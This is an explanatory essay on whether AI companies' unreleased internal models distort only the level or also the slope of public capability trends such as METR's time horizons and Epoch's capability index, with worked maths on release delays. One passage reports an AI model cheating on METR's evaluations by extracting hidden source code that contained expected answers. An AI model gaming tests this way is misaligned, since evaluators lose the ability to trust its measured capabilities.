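# Whether unreleased AI models distort the slope of capability trends or only their level

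## Public capability curves and the models missing from them

Several organisations track AI progress by testing new models and plotting their scores against time. The two most relevant to the debate about unreleased models are METR, a non-profit that evaluates what AI models can do, and Epoch AI, a research institute that collects benchmark results. On both organisations' charts, the best models of successive years lie close to a rising straight line, which forecasters extend to estimate what later models will be able to do.

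Nearly all the recent points on these charts are publicly available models. The companies also have internal models that they have not yet released, and some of these are better than anything on the charts. METR spent 11 weeks in 2026 examining data inside Anthropic and saw test scores for three internal models that beat every public one, as Luisa Rodriguez recounts in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of its own successors). The internal frontier, the best capability inside any laboratory at a given date, was therefore above the public frontier, the best capability among models released by that date. The internal frontier can never be below the public one, because a released model also exists inside the laboratory that built it.

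Suppose the public frontier stands at 150 points on some index and rises by 14 points a year, and the best internal model is 5 points ahead. The public chart then understates today's best capability by 5 points. If the lead is still 5 points a year later, both frontiers have risen by 14 points, and the chart shows the correct pace of progress. If the lead has grown to 9 points, the internal frontier has risen by 18 points, and the chart understates the pace by 4 points a year. If the lead has shrunk, the chart overstates the pace. With a constant lead, a three-year forecast of the best capability based on the chart would be 5 points too low. If the lead grew by 4 points each year, the forecast would be 17 points too low.

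Both readings have been plausible for the same chart. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that, judging by the public models alone, progress could have jumped once, at Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. He thinks the internal models in METR's data rule this out.

### Level, slope and doubling time

The level of a capability curve is its height at a given date, and the slope is how fast it rises. When a quantity grows by the same factor in every period, researchers usually state the slope as a doubling time, the time in which the quantity doubles. If H₀ is the starting value and T the doubling time, the value after a time t is

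H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/T).

Drawn on an ordinary axis, this curve hugs the bottom of the chart for years and then shoots up, and the eye cannot tell steady exponential growth from growth that is speeding up. Taking logarithms to base 2 gives

log₂ H(t) = log₂ H₀ + t/T,

which is a straight line. Its starting level is log₂ H₀ and its slope is 1/T, in doublings per unit of time. A straight line on such a chart means exponential progress, as Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, reminds his readers, and an upward bend means that the doubling time has shortened. Equal vertical distances stand for equal ratios, so a model that is one doubling ahead may be at two hours against one, or at twenty against ten.

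Modest changes in the doubling time make large differences over a year. Doubling every seven months means growing by a factor of 2^(12/7), or about 3.3, each year, and doubling every four months means growing by a factor of 8. The essay *METR Time Horizons* describes growth in METR's data as about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year on the estimates that METR published in January 2026.

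### The two measures

Epoch AI combines each model's results on many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A statistical model estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the capability of each model together, so Epoch can compare two models even if nobody ran them on the same tests. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. A linear axis is enough to plot the trend, and its slope is the number of points gained per year.

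Epoch AI found that the best ECI score grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, a change that roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models. The latest estimate of the slope is 14 points a year since late 2024. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on OpenAI's research, compares this with the 16.4 points a year that OpenAI finds with its internal version of the index, but OpenAI's figure covers only the period since August 2025.

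The scores are less precise than their decimals suggest. Epoch gives Claude Opus 4.5 a score of 149.9, with a range of 146.6 to 152.6. Scores also shift as the data change. OpenAI's o3 scores 144.2 in a table with models up to October 2025 and 146.8 in one with models up to December.

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced a measure with a more tangible unit. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR pays experts to do the tasks and records how long they take. It then runs the model six times on each task, fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon thus describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works. Models are typically several times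 faster than people on the tasks they complete. Most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the answers.

Lee reports that METR's chart put the horizon at about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. METR (2026) had expanded its suite to 228 tasks in January 2026, but only 31 of them take a person eight hours or more, and the suite can't set a tight upper bound on the score of a model that solves most of the hardest tasks. METR now warns on its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

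The slope depends on the period measured. The 2025 paper gave a doubling time of about seven months since 2019. *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard* quotes later METR fits of about 188 days for the whole series and 129 days since 2023. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, gives a doubling time of four months for the chart before METR revised it on 20 November 2026.

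That revision comes from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which again covers public models. METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially while models remained weaker at work that calls for judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. The steep trend therefore applies to work that a program can check, and extending its slope to research as a whole would require further evidence.

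Both measures show that progress sped up in 2024, but Epoch puts the acceleration at 90% in April on its own measure and at 40% in October in METR's data. Even when every released model is counted, the uncertainty in the slope of the public frontier is large enough that it could easily hide an effect from unreleased models.

### How a model gets onto a chart

Anyone tracking AI capabilities has to decide which models to include and what date to give each one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers "public frontier language models", and METR's policy is to publish a horizon once the model is public and METR is confident in the estimate. METR may measure the model earlier. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 over ten business days before deployment and published a summary on 22 September 2026.

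Some released models are also missing from the chart. METR needs at least one to two weeks for an evaluation and has limited capacity, and it warns readers not to treat its results as a complete record of the most capable models. On its page, it names Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a time horizon. In other cases, the measured horizon is doubtful. METR (2026) caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same set-up, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's horizon depends heavily on how those runs are scored.

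METR evaluated Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and added it to its public chart on 8 May, labelled "Claude Mythos Preview (early)", although Anthropic had not released the model generally. Epoch's list of record-setting models instead includes Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released generally in June. For spring 2026, the two charts therefore differ in which models they allow as well as in what they measure.

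Epoch's ECI table includes unreleased models and labels them as such in its access column. Three of them held the record in turn during the winter of 2021–22: DeepMind's Gopher, Google's GLaM, and Megatron-Turing NLG from Microsoft and NVIDIA. Their developers had published test results without offering the models to the public. Internal models are missing from such charts because their scores are unpublished, and secrecy about scores has become common among the leading companies only since then.

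The choice of date can matter as much as the choice of model. Epoch's data list two dates for many entries, the model's first publication and the release of the version Epoch scored. OpenAI presented o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025, 117 days later. The ECI trend uses the April date. Measured from April, the rise in score from o3 to GPT-5 took 113 days, or about 10 points a year on Epoch's December 2025 figures. Measured from December, it took 230 days, or about 5 points a year, and the rise up to o3 becomes correspondingly steeper. The score belongs to the April version, however, and the version OpenAI showed in December may have scored higher or lower. One such shift hardly moves a line fitted to many models over many years, but it can move a line fitted to the few recent models on which claims of acceleration rest.

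### Gaps in months and gaps in points

One curve's lead over another can be measured as a vertical gap or a horizontal gap. The vertical gap is the difference in height on a single date, in index points or doublings. The horizontal gap is the time, in months, between the leading curve reaching a given height and the trailing curve reaching it. If both curves are straight and parallel, the vertical gap equals the slope times the horizontal gap.

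Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are a convenient example because both their curve and that of the best closed models are visible. The example illustrates the measurement but doesn't estimate the gap between internal and public models, because open and closed models mostly come from different companies with different resources, whereas an internal model and a later public one may be the same model at two dates.

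In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were 3 months behind on average, or about 7 ECI points. Its figures for the period since January 2026 are 4 months and 8 points. Neither pair fits the trend's slope of 14 points a year, at which 3 months would be worth only 3.5 points and 7 points would take 6 months.

Much of the trouble arises because a record stays flat until a better model appears and then jumps. Three open-weight models from Epoch's December 2025 table show this. The lag here is the time from the first closed model that matched or beat the open model's score to the open model's release, and the last column gives the gap to the best closed model on that release date.

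| Open-weight model | Release | ECI | First closed model at that height | Lag | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 139.3 | o1, 17 December 2024 | 34 days | 3.0 points |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking | 25 July 2025 | 145.3 | o3, 16 April 2025 | 100 days | 3.5 points |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 145.1 | o3, 16 April 2025 | 204 days | 5.3 points |

DeepSeek-R1 and the Qwen model were about equally far behind in points, but one lag is three times as long as the other because o1 raised the closed-model record from 136.4 to 142.3 in one jump. R1 scored between those two values, and any score in that range would have given it the same lag of 34 days. At 136.4, R1 would have been compared with o1-mini, from September 2024, and its lag would have been 130 days. Epoch's uncertainty range for R1 extends down to 135.2, so measurement error alone could have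 made the difference between a 34-day and a 130-day lag.

Kimi K2 Thinking shows the reverse. It came out fifteen weeks after the Qwen model and scored almost the same, so its lag is fifteen weeks longer, but the closed record had risen by less than 2 points over those weeks. Any uncertainty about dates also affects horizontal gaps. Counted from OpenAI's presentation of o3 in December 2024, Kimi's lag would be 321 days, with the distance in points unchanged. An average over many such cases depends on when one takes the readings, and a reading just after a closed model has jumped ahead combines a large distance with a short lag.

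Outsiders mostly cannot see the leading curve, which tracks internal models. They tend to learn only afterwards how long a model they can now use had already existed. This horizontal gap is usually expressed as the release delay, the time from the completion of a model's training to its public release. A delay in months does not by itself give the missing points, and a single delay, however well documented, does not show whether the slope is distorted. That depends on whether the delay stays the same from one model to the next.

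## The case that hidden models shift only the level

If laboratories always wait the same length of time before releasing a model, the public sees the same progress as their staff, only later. A chart of released models then understates capability on any given date but has the correct slope. Fitting a trend to release dates implicitly assumes this constant delay, and so does treating the slope of METR's or Epoch AI's chart as the pace of AI progress in general.

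### Moving a line to the right

Write C(t) for the internal frontier at time t and P(t) for the public frontier. If every record-setting model reaches the public exactly D after its completion, and with the same score, then

P(t) = C(t − D).

Suppose that the internal frontier is a straight line, C(t) = a + bt, where a is the starting level and b the slope. Putting t − D in place of t gives

P(t) = a + b(t − D) = (a − bD) + bt.

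Both lines have slope b. The public line is the internal line shifted right by D, so it is bD below the internal line on every date.

If the best models improve by 15 index points a year and each is released after a 4-month delay, the public frontier trails the hidden one by 5 points (15 × 4/12) but still rises by 15 points a year.

If time horizons double every T months and public models lag internal ones by D months, the internal horizon is always 2^(D/T) times as long as the public one. For example, when the delay and the doubling time are both 4 months, a public horizon of 16 hours means an internal horizon of 32 hours. Eight months later, the horizons are 64 and 128 hours, and the ratio is still two. With a doubling time of 7 months, the same delay would make the internal horizon only about 1.5 times as long as the public one.

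The slope can stay the same even if the released model is weaker than the internal one. Suppose a company always releases a cheaper version that scores 2 points less than the model it keeps. The public line is then another 2 points lower but still parallel. Any loss that is the same for every model, whether measured in points on an index or as a ratio of horizons, changes only the level.

A constant delay also preserves a bend in the trend. Epoch AI has fitted eight kinds of curve to its capability data, including one that can be either a single line or two lines joined at a break, depending on the data. The acceleration of about 90% that Epoch found in April 2024 is a break of this kind. With a constant delay of 4 months, progress inside the laboratories would have sped up by the same 90% in December 2023. Between those dates, the public slope would still have shown the earlier, slower rate,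 which is why the argument is simplest for a straight line.

Real frontiers rise in steps. A laboratory might complete a model every six months, each 7.5 points better than the last, and release each one after four months. Its internal lead would be 7.5 points for four months and zero for the next two, which averages 5 points, as with the straight lines. An outsider who visited on a random day would find a much better unreleased model two times out of three, even though the public slope is correct. Finding such a model on one date is therefore no evidence against a constant delay.

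Data from the same laboratory can also show a false acceleration. Suppose it completes a model with a score of 150 in January, releases it in May, and completes one with a score of 157.5 in July. Measured between completion dates, the gain is 7.5 points in six months, or 15 a year. An analyst who plots the first model at its release and the second, still unreleased, at its completion will find a gain of 7.5 points in two months, or 45 a year. Peter Wildeford, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, holds that the recent acceleration is visible only if one counts internal models. A defender of the constant delay would first need to check whether such a comparison dates all its models in the same way.

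### What the level error costs a forecaster

Let K be a score at which a model becomes dangerous or useful enough to matter. The internal frontier reaches K at time (K − a)/b, and the public frontier reaches it at (K − a)/b + D. The public chart therefore lags by D at every threshold.

Suppose the public frontier stands at 150 points today and rises by 15 a year. A forecaster would expect it to reach 180 in 24 months. If public models trail internal ones by 4 months, the internal frontier is already at 155 and will reach 180 in 20 months. For a threshold of 153, a forecaster using public scores would expect a wait of about two and a half months, although a laboratory passed that score about a month and a half ago.

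An error of four months is minor for a forecast that runs to the 2030s, but much more serious for a government that wants safeguards in place before any laboratory has a model of a certain strength, because a laboratory may have one before the public trend reaches that level. The government can correct its dates by subtracting D, if it knows D. Forecasts about what customers will be able to use need no correction, since the public frontier is the right curve for them.

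The forecast rate of progress is the same on both lines. Going from 150 to 180 takes two years on either one, so a forecaster can use public data to estimate correctly how much time society has between one capability and the next.

For time horizons, the level error is also modest compared with the measurement error. In January 2026, METR's upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times its central estimate, down from 4.4 times under the earlier version of the test suite. A level error of a factor of two would fit within either margin. But this comparison slightly understates the effect of the release delay, because measurement errors partly cancel when one fits a trend to many models, while a constant delay shifts every point in the same direction.

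### Why public data cannot reveal a constant delay

A line fitted to public models has two numbers, a level and a slope. Call them α and β. If the delay is constant, then

β = b and α = a − bD.

The slope fitted to public models is the internal slope, α. The fitted level depends on two unknowns, the internal level a and the release delay D, and a single equation can't separate them. If the public frontier is at 150 and rises by 15 points a year, the internal frontier could be at 150 with no delay, 155 with a four-month delay, or 165 with a one-year delay. All three cases produce the same public models on the same dates. Another ten years of releases would make the estimate of α more precise but still wouldn't determine D.

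To find the delay D, an outsider needs a fact from inside a laboratory, such as the date it completed a model or the score of a model it hasn't released. If the delay is constant, one completion date is enough. The practical attraction of this view is that a forecaster can measure the slope without knowing anything about internal models.

Epoch AI finds that the frontier of its index has advanced linearly since September 2024. Steady internal progress would produce a straight public line if the release delay were constant, but it would also produce one, with a different slope, if the delay lengthened steadily. The linear public trend therefore can't confirm that the delay is constant, so the case has to rest on what is known or believed about how laboratories release models.

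### Irregular delays

Laboratories don't release models on a fixed schedule, and the records on Epoch's index come at very uneven intervals. The record rose by 6.0 points in the 96 days from o1-mini to o1, by 2.0 points in the 104 days from o1 to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and by 2.4 points in the 16 days from Gemini 2.5 Pro to o3. Uneven progress or noisy scores could produce this pattern even if the delays were equal, but equal delays would be a strange coincidence among companies with different products, tests and computing resources.

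Some models come out early and others late, so the errors in their dates average out in the level. Irregular delays still flatten the fitted slope, because they put random errors on the horizontal axis. Random errors in the scores, on the vertical axis, make the slope less precise without biasing it in either direction.

To see by how much, let x be the date on which a laboratory completes a model, D that model's own delay, and r = x + D its release date. The model's score is y = a + bx, since it depends on when the laboratory built the model. A chart plots y against r. The usual method of fitting a line, least squares, gives the slope

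Cov(r, y) / Var(r),

where the variance, Var, measures how widely a quantity spreads around its average, and the covariance, Cov, measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. Substituting for r and y in the numerator gives

Cov(x + D, a + bx) = b Var(x) + b Cov(D, x).

If the delay is independent of the completion date, the last term is zero. The denominator is then Var(x) + Var(D), and the result is

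fitted slope = b × Var(x) / (Var(x) + Var(D)).

The fraction is below 1 unless every model has the same delay. The average delay doesn't affect it, so delays that vary between zero and two months change the slope, even though a delay of exactly a year for every model would not.

Differences in release delay flatten the trend line. The last models released in any period include a disproportionate number with long delays. These are older and weaker than their release dates suggest, so they pull down the right end of the line. The first models released include many with short delays, which are newer and stronger than average for their release dates and lift the left end.

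Completion dates spread evenly over L months have a variance of L²/12, which is 48 for a 24-month period. If the delays have a standard deviation of 3 months, their variance is 3², or 9, and the fitted slope is 48/(48 + 9), or 84%, of the true one. A true pace of 15 points a year would look like 12.6, and a true doubling time of 4 months would look like 4.75. Over 72 months, the variance of the completion dates is 432, and the fitted slope is 432/(432 + 9), or 98%, of the true one. The pace would look like 14.7 points a year and the doubling time like 4.1 months.

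The table gives the fitted slope as a share of the true slope for other periods and delays.

| Period of completion dates | Delays vary by 1 month (standard deviation) | 2 months | 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 92% | 75% | 57% |
| 24 months | 98% | 92% | 84% |
| 36 months | 99% | 96% | 92% |
| 72 months | 99.8% | 99% | 98% |

Irregular delays hardly affect the slope measured over six years, but they matter over one or two years, and recent claims of acceleration rest on periods of about that length. On average, though, these delays make recent progress look slower, so they hide a real acceleration rather than create a false one. For example, if progress has been steady at 15 points a year and the delays have a standard deviation of 3 months, a fit to the last six years gives 14.7 points a year and a fit to the last two gives 12.6, an apparent slowdown of 14%.

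With few models, chance adds further error to the fitted slope. For ten models over two years with the same delays, the slope would typically differ from its expected value of 12.6 by about 1.7 points in either direction. A short series can therefore occasionally show a spurious acceleration.

Flattening also adds to the level error. At the centre of a two-year period of data, the fitted line is below the internal line by the amount the average delay implies, which is 5 points if that delay is 4 months. By the end of the period, a year later, the gap has grown by 2.4 points to 7.4, and it grows by another 2.4 points with each further year of extrapolation.

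These figures assume that the analyst fits every model and that a model's delay is unrelated to its completion date. METR's and Epoch AI's charts don't meet the first condition, because by default they fit trends only to models that set a record on release. For example, one laboratory might complete a model in January and release it in July, while another completes a better model in March and releases it in May. The January model would never set a record, so the fit would omit it. Models with unusually long delays tend to drop out in this way, so the remaining delays vary less. Applying the formula to the delays of all models will therefore overstate the flattening. METR also skips some releases, which leaves fewer points and lets chance affect the fit more.

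The second condition fails if delays grow or shrink over the years. Cov(D, x) is then nonzero, and the estimated slope can be too high or too low.

Delays at the frontier can vary even if each company's delay is constant. If two companies take turns building the best model, and one always waits two months to release while the other waits six, the average delay is four months and the standard deviation is two. A fit to all their models over two years would then give a slope 92% as steep as the true one. The public frontier is an exact delayed copy of the internal one only if the companies that set the records share the same delay, or if one company always leads.

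### Competition and the length of the delay

There is reason to expect release delays to be short, and short delays can't vary much, though nobody has shown that they are constant. If every delay is between zero and four months, the standard deviation can't exceed two months, a maximum reached only if half the models are released immediately and half after four months. A fit to two years of models would then recover at least 92% of the true slope, and a fit to six years at least 99%, provided the delays don't drift over time.

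*How useful is the information you get*, a post by Buck and Anders on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that companies now deploy their models fairly quickly after they finish training and evaluating them, largely because of mounting competition. OpenAI kept GPT-4 back for about seven months after the first phase of its training and o1 for about ten months, but the lead it had after ChatGPT has since shrunk, and Buck and Anders doubt that it could still hold back a leading model for seven months. They therefore think employees no longer learn about capabilities much sooner than outsiders do.

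The mechanism is plausible because a company that holds back its best model gives up revenue and risks a rival's release making the model look ordinary. At 15 points a year, a four-month wait cuts 5 points from whatever lead the model had when the company finished it.

Buck and Anders sum up their view by comparing a job at an AI company to a crystal ball that sees 2.5 months ahead. The 2.5 months is Buck's guess at the value of all inside information to a safety researcher, not an estimate of the release delay. He considers knowledge of alignment training and of how the companies work more important than early knowledge of capabilities. When Buck and Anders say that companies deploy quickly, they count from the end of the evaluations, not from the end of training. The release delay D is longer because it includes the evaluations.

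Scores can also become public before the model does. Buck and Anders note that Anthropic published evaluation results for Claude Mythos one month after deploying the model internally, when it had no plans to release the model. A chart that includes unreleased models with published results would show Mythos only about a month after its internal deployment. Publishing results shortens the public's wait for information even when a company withholds the model, but companies choose whether to publish.

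More recent evidence is less consistent with quick deployment. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* lists three Anthropic models that finished training between July and October 2026 and were still unreleased when METR reported on them on 5 November. The oldest had been finished for at least three months. This is still compatible with a constant delay. A laboratory that completes a model every five or six weeks and releases each one after four months will always have about three unreleased models. A list from a single date can't show whether that number is steady or growing.

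Competition is also better evidence that delays are short than that they are constant. If OpenAI used to wait seven or ten months to release a model and competition has since forced it to release faster, the slope would be affected while the delay was shrinking. Pressure from rivals could hold the delay steady only once it had fallen to the minimum time needed to test a model and prepare it for release. Buck and Anders don't expect the pressure to last. If one company pulls clearly ahead, perhaps because its models are speeding up its own research, they think it will have less reason to release its best models and the gap between internal and public models will widen.

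## The case that a changing delay alters the slope

Even if internal progress is steady, the public frontier's slope will be too shallow if release delays lengthen over the years and too steep if they shorten. Such a change in delays is plausible because companies choose each model's release date separately, often taking their rivals into account.

### How fast completion dates advance

Write D(t) for the age of the best public model on date t, counted from the completion of its training. On the day a company releases a record-setting model, this age is its release delay. The public frontier is then

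P(t) = C(t − D(t)).

Differentiating with the chain rule gives

P′(t) = C′(t − D) × (1 − D′),

where a prime marks a rate of change. C′(t − D) is the internal slope at the time when the laboratory completed the model that is now public, and D′ is the number of months by which the delay grows per calendar month.

The factor 1 − D′ is the amount of internal progress, in months, that reaches the public in one month. Suppose the best public model on 1 June is one that a laboratory completed on 1 March, a delay of three months. If the delay is still three months on 1 July, the public has the model completed on 1 April and has gained a full month of progress. If the delay has grown to three and a half months, the public has only the model completed in mid-March and has gained half a month. If it has shrunk to two and a half months, the public has the model completed in mid-April and has gained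 a month and a half.

The same formula describes the Doppler effect. A listener who moves away from a loudspeaker hears a lower note than the one it plays, because the sound takes longer and longer to arrive. A constant delay, however long, does not change the pitch. DSPRelated's *Doppler Simulation* derives the effect for a delay line, a device that stores a signal and plays it back later. If the delay grows by a tenth of a second every second, the tone comes out 10% lower. Puckette (2006), in *Variable and fractional shifts*, gives the version for digital sound and notes that changing the delay by one sample in every hundred shifts the pitch very noticeably.

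If the internal frontier is a straight line with slope b, and D′ is the rate at which the delay grows, the public slope is b(1 − D′) and a true doubling time of T appears as T/(1 − D′). A changing delay can also hide a real change of pace. Suppose internal progress speeds up from 15 to 20 points a year just as the delay starts to grow by a quarter of a month each month. The public frontier still rises by 20 × 0.75 = 15 points a year, so outsiders can't see the acceleration.

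### Steady drifts and a halt in releases

Suppose time horizons inside the laboratories double every 4 months, and the delay grows from 2 months to 5 over one year. The delay's growth rate, D′, is then 3/12, or 0.25, and the public doubling time is 4/(1 − 0.25), or about 5.3 months. If the internal horizon rises from 16 hours to 128 that year, the public one rises from about 11 hours to 54, which is only nine months of internal progress. The internal horizon is 1.4 times as long as the public one at the start of the year and 2.4 times as long at the end.

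If the delay shrinks from 7 months to 1 over two years, D′ is −6/24, or −0.25, and the doubling time of 4 months appears to be 4/1.25, or 3.2 months. The starting figure of 7 months is roughly the delay for GPT-4, although *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) reports that OpenAI had the model available internally for six. The public receives 30 months of progress in 24 months. A forecaster who compares this with an earlier period of constant delay will see a 25% acceleration, although the laboratories have kept the same pace. Extending the steeper line by another year makes the horizon grow by a factor of 13, when the true factor is 8.

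If the laboratories stop releasing better models, the best public model gets one month older each month. D′ is then 1, so the public slope is zero. The internal slope is unchanged, but it can't be inferred from the public trend, because multiplying any internal slope by zero gives the same flat line.

A single company can come close to this with its best model. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a post on the AI Futures notes blog, noted that Claude Mythos was still unreleased four months after its first internal deployment on 24 February 2026. The post also considers a policy of delaying models long enough that they never advance the public frontier, to give defenders against misuse the largest possible advantage. It warns that such a policy would be costly and hard to sustain, and that a later jump in public capabilities could leave society less prepared than gradual progress would. Other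 companies' releases keep the public frontier moving, so the slope falls to zero only if all the leading companies stop releasing models.

These examples measure the drift against release dates. An analyst working from a list of completion dates and delays can easily measure it against completion dates instead, which gives a different result. Suppose a model completed on 1 January waits 2 months for release and one completed a year later waits 5. Their releases are 15 months apart, so the public sees 12 months of progress spread over 15. The measured slope is 80% of the true one, and a doubling time of 4 months appears to be 5. This error is smaller than when the delay grows by the same 3 months over 12 months of releases.

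### When the delay changes once

A delay may also change once and then stay at its new value. A new law might add three months of testing to every release, or a company might drop a review. The public frontier then moves from one line to a parallel one, and the slope is wrong only during the move.

If the delay rises abruptly from 2 months to 5, no better model comes out for three months. The public frontier stays flat, then resumes its old slope three months behind its earlier trend line, which is 3.75 points lower at 15 points a year. If the delay falls abruptly from 5 months to 2, three months' worth of models come out together. The frontier jumps by 3.75 points and continues at the old slope. For a time horizon that doubles every 4 months, the jump is a factor of about 1.7.

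A line fitted to a short series that includes the jump will be too steep. Suppose models appear evenly over a year and the jump of 3.75 points comes in the middle. A least-squares line through them has a slope of about 20.6 points a year instead of 15, because a jump in the middle of a series raises the slope by 1.5 times its height divided by the length of the series. The doubling time would appear to be 2.9 months instead of 4. In a six-year series, the same jump would add less than 1 point a year. A fit that begins after the jump recovers the true slope, so the false acceleration fades as new models come out.

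Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) describes this ambiguity in METR's data. The horizon had been doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 historically, but the data also seemed consistent with a single bump at OpenAI's o3 followed by growth closer to the historical rate. Mowshowitz similarly concedes that public models alone could show a single jump at Claude Mythos. A jump can come from a real advance or from a shorter delay before release, and the scores and release dates are the same in both cases.

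Epoch AI has tried to separate jumps from changes in slope. Of the curves it fitted, the one with independent lines for reasoning models and other models best predicted later data on three of four capability measures. Reasoning models had a one-off jump and a trend roughly two to three times as steep as that of other models. A single cut in the delay could explain the jump but not the steeper trend after it.

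Epoch also repeated its analysis with scores interpolated between record-setting releases, because more releases alone can look like faster progress. This corrects for how often models come out but not for the delay before release, since the interpolated curve still uses release dates.

Epidemiologists have a similar problem with cases that are reported late. *A renewal-equation approach to estimating Rt and infectious disease case counts* notes that reporting delays often shorten during an outbreak as health systems improve. It simulates an outbreak in which the average delay drops from 12 days to 5 after day 50. Its method can allow for such a change, but the estimates are sensitive to the analyst's assumptions about which periods have a constant delay. Epidemiologists can at least look up both when each patient fell ill and when the case was reported, whereas outsiders know only the release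 date for most AI models.

### The length of the series

Defenders of the public slope can reply that random variation in the delay is harmless and that any drift is small compared with the years of data behind the trend. *Observation delays can bias inference of selective advantage in evolutionary competition* (2026), a paper on measuring how fast competing variants spread, supports the first claim with a proof about cases that grow exponentially and are recorded after a random delay. For cases with a delay of d, the recorded number at time t is proportional to e^(r(t − d)), which equals e^(−rd) × e^(rt). Averaging over the delays changes the constant multiplying e^(rt) but not the growth rate r.

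The proof applies away from the edges of the data, and it requires that the distribution of delays stays the same and that the exponential form holds over the whole period the cases come from. Irregular delays flatten the trend in a short series of models through an edge effect, which arises at the two ends of the series. If the average delay drifts, the proof no longer applies, and the reply depends on the length of the series.

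Let W be the length of the series and ΔD the total change in the delay over it. If the delay changes at a steady rate, that rate, D′, is ΔD/W, which is also the proportional error in the slope.

| Length of the series | Error if the delay changes by 3 months | Error if it changes by 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 4% | 8% |
| 3 years | 8% | 17% |
| 2 years | 13% | 25% |
| 1 year | 25% | 50% |
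| 6 months | 50% | 100% |

Over six years, even a 6-month change in the delay before models are released would make a doubling time of 7 months appear to be 6.5 months if the delay shrinks or 7.6 if it grows. METR's long-run trend is already uncertain by about this much. Over one year, the same change would make a doubling time of 4 months appear to be 2.7 or 8 months. A changing delay therefore has little effect on estimates of the pace of progress since 2019, but it could undermine claims that the pace changed in the past year.

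Such claims tend to rest on little data at first. *METR time horizons now 10x year* reports that METR first suggested a faster trend, with a doubling every 3 to 5 months, on the basis of six data points, although its larger update in 2026 supported it. Redwood's figures for 2025 come from less than a year of releases. To make a constant doubling time of 185 days look like 135, the delay would have had to shrink by about 11 days a month, or three months over an eight-month period. That is a large change, but possible for a company that used to wait half a year.

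Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* examines an even shorter period. On the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, Claude Mythos appeared to represent about six months of progress in two months, but outside estimates of its score on Epoch's index were on trend. Todd suspects the indices differ because Anthropic's contains more agentic and coding tasks.

A change in the delay between internal deployment and publication could also exaggerate the acceleration. The scores for Mythos came out about a month after its internal deployment. If the previous record model's scores had come out four months after its internal deployment, the two models would be five months apart inside the company but two months apart on the chart. Six months of progress would then have taken five months instead of two, an acceleration of 20% instead of 200%. The four-month delay is an assumption,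 but without internal dates, a two-month comparison can establish little.

The table also assumes that the change in the delay is limited. If the delay grows by 3 months every year, ΔD grows in proportion to W, and the error is 25% whether the series covers one year or ten. A longer series then makes the estimate more precise but does not reduce this error.

### Delays that run out and delays that grow

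A delay can't fall below zero, so a shrinking delay can steepen the public slope only for a limited time. If the delay starts at 7 months and shrinks by a quarter of a month each month, the public slope is 25% too steep for 28 months, until the delay reaches zero. If it shrinks twice as fast, the slope is 50% too steep, but only for 14 months. Over a series of length W, a delay that starts at D₀ can therefore overstate the slope by a fraction of at most D₀/W.

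Puckette's *Pitch shifting* (2006) describes the corresponding limit for sound. The larger the shift in pitch, the less time an engineer can sustain it before the delay line runs out, and the engineer can then continue only by resetting the delay with a sudden jump. A laboratory could likewise shorten its delay again only after letting it grow, and the public frontier would stall while the delay grew.

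Once the delay stops shrinking, the public slope falls back to the internal one. In the example where a 4-month doubling time appears to be 3.2 months, the apparent doubling time returns to 4 months. An observer who mistook the steep period for a real acceleration would then see a slowdown, which would also be an effect of the changing delay.

A shrinking release delay can make the public trend too steep only until the delay reaches zero, but a lengthening delay can make it too flat for as long as companies keep extending it. The delay can't grow by more than a month per month, because released models remain available and the public frontier therefore never falls.

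This limit can be used to test whether shrinking delays caused the acceleration in 2024. Epoch's trend for reasoning models is two to three times as steep as its trend for other models. If the internal slope was constant and the delay had previously been steady, the delay would have had to shrink by one to two months every month to produce this difference. A 7-month delay would have disappeared within seven months. The faster trend had lasted well over a year when Epoch published its analysis in April 2026, so shrinking delays can't explain most of it. They could still explain part of it, and much of a smaller or briefer change such as the one Redwood describes.

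### Models that never come out

Companies never release some of their models. According to The Indian Express, the Anthropic data that METR examined included a 2022 model codenamed "Unreleased 2022". AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) mentions Gemini for Google, a coding assistant that Google trained on its proprietary data and offers only to its engineers. It also says that companies may never release some important systems.

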